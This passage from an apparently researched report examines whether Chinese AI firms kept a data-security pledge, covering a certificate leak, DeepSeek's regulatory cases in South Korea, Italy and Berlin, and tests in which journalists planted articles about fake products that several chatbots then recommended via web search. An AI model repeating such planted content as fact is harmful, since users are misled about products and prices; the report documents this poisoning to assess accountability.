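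360 called the leak a packaging mistake. In a statement published in GMT Eight's *360 responded to the "Security lobster" private key leakage*, the company says it has revoked the certificate. It also says the certificate only protected communication between programs on the user's own computer, so nobody could have used it to intercept data on the internet. DomainTools, relying partly on reports about the software, believed the assistant contacts 360's servers under that domain. If 360 is right, the key was of little use to an attacker. A recording of the assistant's network traffic would show which account is right.

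Neither account includes evidence that anyone obtained user data. 360 published one of its own secrets, which literally breaks the promise to protect business secrets, but the proven harm is much smaller than in DeepSeek's case. Two leaks at two companies are too few to show how often the 22 signatories break the promise.

### Planted web content and data poisoning

Chinese journalists have shown that it is easy to feed false information to chatbots. *GEO“口碑”两极 AI搜索遭遇信任危机* (2026), an article in the Zhejiang legal newspaper 浙江法治报, describes a reporter who invented a smart cup with a brand name that sounds like "all fake" in Chinese and spread articles about it online. Within hours, several leading chatbots recommended the cup and added a made-up price.

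The state broadcaster CCTV presented a similar test on 15 March, in its annual consumer-rights programme. The test concerned generative engine optimisation (GEO), the business of getting products into AI-generated answers. This time the fake product was a fitness tracker called Apollo-9, and several AI systems recommended it within days, according to GMT Eight's *In‑Depth Analysis Of The “GEO Chaos” Exposed On 315* (2026). Jungco (2026) reports in *China Probe* that it outranked real products.

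The chatbots had almost certainly searched the web while answering and relied on the false articles they found. Chinese coverage calls this "poisoning", but the articles had probably not entered anyone's training data, because developers need far longer than a few hours to train and release a model.

This difference matters because Commitment III links the duty on poisoning to the accuracy of training data. On a strict reading, a chatbot that repeats a planted article does not break the promise. *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, from the Chinese data-industry outlet 数据猿, defines poisoning more broadly, to include false material planted in training, in later fine-tuning or in the sources a model looks up. By that definition, the chatbots in these tests failed. The accounts do not name them all, so it is hard to say which signatories were responsible. A GEO marketer interviewed by 浙江法治报 did mention ByteDance's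 Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao and DeepSeek when explaining how to influence AI search.

The weakness may also have persisted after the broadcast. On a personal blog, aritang writes that a video creator repeated the trick with another fake product the next day, and that it worked again. The chatbots now identified Apollo-9 as a fake, but apparently because news reports about the hoax had replaced the planted articles in their search results. This adds only a little to CCTV's result, because a blog is thin evidence and one day is too short for a company to build a proper defence.

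Planted articles could still end up in training data when developers collect text from the web for their next models. To test whether signatories filter them out, someone would have to ask a newly trained model about the fake product with web search switched off. The Chinese tests did not do this, so they don't show whether any signatory detects poisoned training data. Of the duties in Commitment III, detecting such data goes furthest beyond what the law requires.

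### Personal data in models' answers

Personal data in a model's answer may come from its training data, private files or the public web. Data from the public web would not suggest that a signatory had failed to protect data in its care.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Content Embeds Undisclosed Ads and Exposes Personal Data in China* (2025), a machine-written summary in its AI incidents monitor, describes Chinese investigations that found phone numbers in chatbots' answers. It links the numbers to the marketing business that promotes products through planted articles. They may therefore have come from web pages, and some may be contact details that advertisers wanted people to see. Their appearance in answers could still harm the people concerned, but it is not evidence that a model had memorised private data or passed on another user's chats.

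Models also invent personal details. *China's DeepSeek AI is full of misinformation* (Meyer, 2025) reports that in January 2025 a tester got DeepSeek's model to produce personal data, but the data was fabricated. A convincing test would need to confirm that the details are real and that the model could not have found them through a web search.

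## What regulators in China and abroad found

Of the known official actions against signatories, South Korea's case against DeepSeek is the most relevant to Commitment III. The country's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts that Korean users typed into its chatbot to Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division, without the users' consent. Volcano Engine had signed the Commitments too. Authorities in Italy and Berlin also acted against DeepSeek, but mostly on grounds that the pledge doesn't cover.

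### South Korea's findings

DeepSeek launched its chatbot in South Korea on 15 January 2025, three weeks after the signing. On 31 January, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) asked the company how it handled personal data. The PIPC had to email its questions because DeepSeek had no representative in the country, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how governments responded to the company. DeepSeek admitted that it had not taken Korean law into account when it launched its service worldwide.

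The PIPC soon discovered that user data was going to ByteDance and recommended a pause. DeepSeek took the app off Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February, but existing users could keep using it. The PIPC had not yet disclosed which data ByteDance had received, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*.

The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent personal data to four or five companies in China and the United States, according to MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025). The data included details of users' devices, networks and apps, and Volcano Engine also received users' prompts. NowSecure had already seen DeepSeek's iPhone app send device data to Volcano Engine, but prompts can reveal far more. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user interface.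 The PIPC considered the full text of prompts unnecessary for this, and DeepSeek blocked new transfers of prompts from 10 April.

The inspection also revealed security flaws. Christakis and Raj report that these included problems with access controls around DeepSeek's development environments, where engineers build and test software, and that DeepSeek fixed them before the inspection ended. Access control is one of the duties in Commitment III, so this is official evidence of a lapse. The description is too brief to show how serious the flaws were or whether they were connected to the open database that Wiz found.

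The PIPC also found that DeepSeek used prompts to develop its models and gave users no way to refuse at launch. The privacy policy mentioned only "service provision and improvement", and the PIPC considered this insufficient notice. *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (Korea JoongAng Daily, 2025) reports that DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March, after the PIPC had raised the issue. The PIPC's finding on notice suggests that a vague clause is not always enough to authorise a company to train on chats. In Europe, Christakis and Raj could not find a clear opt-out from training in the privacy policy dated 22 December 2025.

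### The orders and what followed

The PIPC told DeepSeek to immediately delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve the security of its systems, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). These were formally recommendations, but they would have the force of a binding order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report what it had done. Accounts of the case do not mention a fine.

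DeepSeek restored downloads on 28 April, about ten weeks after the pause began. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted the recommendations, while Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. The difference matters because DeepSeek had not yet confirmed that the prompts held by Volcano Engine were deleted, and stopping new transfers does not remove data already on that company's servers.

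There is little later evidence on compliance. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*, an entry in a tracker of digital regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. But the "finding" it cites came during the final of a competition for good public administration. The PIPC may only have been presenting its work on the case, so the entry is weak evidence of a new inspection.

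In September 2026, the PIPC followed up on companies whose privacy policies it had rated inadequate the year before and found that DeepSeek had answered Korean users' privacy questions in Chinese. NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신* (2026) reports that four other companies received similar recommendations. Wrtn, a Korean AI company, had not answered at all, and OpenAI had directed callers to an email address but had not replied to emails sent there. These lapses make it harder for Korean users to exercise their rights, but they aren't security failures.

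### Did the transfer to Volcano Engine break the promise?

Commitment III restricts access to operational data to "authorized use only", but does not specify who must authorise it. DeepSeek could argue that it authorised the access itself when it engaged Volcano Engine. But on that reading, the promise would restrict only intruders and disobedient employees, and a company could never break it by deliberately transferring data, no matter how little its users knew about the transfer.

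The more natural reading of "authorized" requires a valid legal basis, because the pledge expressly covers user privacy and Chinese law also restricts the sharing of users' inputs. DeepSeek had neither told its Korean users about the transfer nor obtained their consent, and the PIPC saw no need for DeepSeek to send full prompts. DeepSeek therefore probably broke its promise, though this is an inference, since the PIPC decided only whether the company had complied with Korean law. The pledge has no territorial limit, so it also covers users in South Korea.

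DeepSeek blocked the transfer of prompts only during an official inspection, almost four weeks after CAICT's reporting deadline. The regulator seems to have influenced the company's conduct more than the pledge did.

Volcano Engine is much less open to criticism. It received the data from a customer and may not have known whether DeepSeek's users had agreed to the transfer. Accounts of the case do not describe any leak or misuse by the company.

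### Italy's block and Berlin's notice

On 28 January 2025, within days of the chatbot's sudden success, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent questions to two DeepSeek companies, one named after Hangzhou and the other after Beijing. They replied that they had not entered the Italian market, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply wholly insufficient in its press release *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks DeepSeek* (2025). On 30 January it ordered both companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

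Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists several breaches of the GDPR. DeepSeek had not cooperated properly, had no representative in the EU, and had not given a clear legal basis for each use of data. Its privacy policy was incomplete and available only in English. The breach that sounds closest to Commitment III is of Article 32, on security, but the authority based this finding on a statement in DeepSeek's privacy policy that it stores data in China. The decision is therefore weak evidence about DeepSeek's technical security. The authority did not test DeepSeek's encryption or access controls, and the decision does not mention the open database that Wiz had disclosed the day before.

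The Garante's decision is better evidence of which company was responsible. The PIPC's finding named the Hangzhou company, as Lee and Yim (2025) report in *South Korea says DeepSeek transferred user data, prompts without consent*, but it was the Beijing company that had signed the Commitments. The Garante declared both companies controllers, the GDPR's term for those who decide how and why to process personal data. This makes it harder for DeepSeek to argue that the signatory had nothing to do with the chatbot.

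Italy's order was still in force on 29 January 2026, when Christakis and Raj published their study.

The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) relied on a different part of the GDPR. Article 46(1) allows companies to transfer personal data to countries that the EU has not recognised as offering adequate protection, such as China, only if they provide appropriate safeguards. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, found DeepSeek's evidence of equivalent protection unconvincing. On 6 May 2025 the office asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from Germany, stop the transfers or make them lawful. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the office reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

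Such a notice requires the app stores to review the complaint but does not require them to remove the app. Apple and Google kept the app, which was still available in Germany in January 2026. Christakis and Raj also dispute the legal ground. They cite guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The guidelines say that a company outside the EU that collects data directly from users in the EU is not making a "transfer" under Article 46. If they are right, the commissioner chose the wrong article, but DeepSeek still had to comply with the rest of the GDPR, including its rules on security.

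### Three complaints that people often run together

Critics of DeepSeek complain that its security is weak, that it uses or shares data without consent, and that the Chinese state could obtain the data. The three regulators gave these complaints very different weight.

| Authority | Weak security | Use or transfer without consent | Access by the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's PIPC | Flaws, including in access controls, which DeepSeek fixed | Prompts sent to Volcano Engine; no opt-out from training at launch | No finding |
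| Italy's Garante | Storage in China treated as a security breach | No clear legal basis for each use of data | Not a stated ground |
| Berlin commissioner | Not a stated ground | Not a stated ground | A main reason for finding the transfers unlawful |

Governments that banned DeepSeek from official devices often combined the complaints. According to Christakis and Raj, the governor of Virginia cited both a security fault, the app's disabled encryption, and the login page's link to the state-owned China Mobile. Belgium and Canada described their bans as preventive or precautionary. Such bans can be reasonable without proof that anyone has misused data, but they are not findings that a company broke its promise.

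Only the first two complaints are relevant to Commitment III. The Berlin commissioner objects to the powers of the Chinese authorities and the lack of remedies for users. Lawful state access presumably counts as authorised, so DeepSeek could keep its promise fully and still not satisfy the commissioner. The press release does not report any case of officials obtaining a German user's chats.

Responding to the third complaint, China's Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had never asked companies or individuals to collect or store data "through illegal means" and never would, according to Coinlive's *Chinese AI App Under Fire In South Korea Over Unauthorised Data Transfers*. He also objected to the politicisation of trade and technology. His reply does not address the Berlin commissioner's concern about access that Chinese law permits.

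### The limits of findings about one company

These findings, like most of the outside security research, concern DeepSeek and do not show how most other signatories behaved. They are good evidence of what DeepSeek did in early 2025, especially in South Korea, where the regulator inspected DeepSeek and the company changed its practices in response.

The results also depended on what each regulator could enforce. DeepSeek cooperated quickly in South Korea and slowly in most of Europe. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to the PIPC's reputation for tough enforcement, such as ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They add that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees when it became famous, so some of its failures may reflect a lack of staff rather than a decision to ignore regulators. A specific order could also work in Europe, where DeepSeek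 appointed an EU representative on 28 May 2025, one week after the Greek regulator ordered it to.

### Enforcement in China

Chinese regulators are much better placed to inspect all 22 signatories. *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025), a monthly review by the law firm Bird & Bird, reports that enforcement on cybersecurity and personal information steadily intensified in May 2025. That month, an official notice listed apps that had collected personal data improperly, reportedly including the AI assistant of Zhipu, a signatory. Even if that report is correct, Zhipu could have broken the law without breaking this promise, because Commitment III is about protecting data and does not limit what a company may collect.

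The Cyberspace Administration of China also runs campaigns on AI, and the first phase of its 2026 campaign reportedly dealt with more than 14,000 products. Without a breakdown, this total is not a measure of data security. The products may have had other faults, such as forbidden content or a missing registration, and the total does not show whether any of them came from a signatory.

Chinese regulators also do not seem to have announced a penalty for DeepSeek's open database. If they handled the matter privately, other companies could not learn from the case.

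### Has anyone enforced the Commitments?

Neither regulators nor the AIIA seem to have publicly cited the Commitments against a company. The Italian and Berlin authorities relied on EU law, and the PIPC relied on South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. This is unsurprising, because regulators enforce statutes, and foreign ones have no power to enforce a Chinese industry pledge.

The AIIA's silence is harder to excuse, because the Korean case involved two of its signatories and a government body had already established the main facts. The alliance could have asked both companies for an explanation without doing its own technical investigation. It may have done so privately, but neither company seems to have lost its place, since CAICT still counted 22 signatories nine months after the Korean findings.
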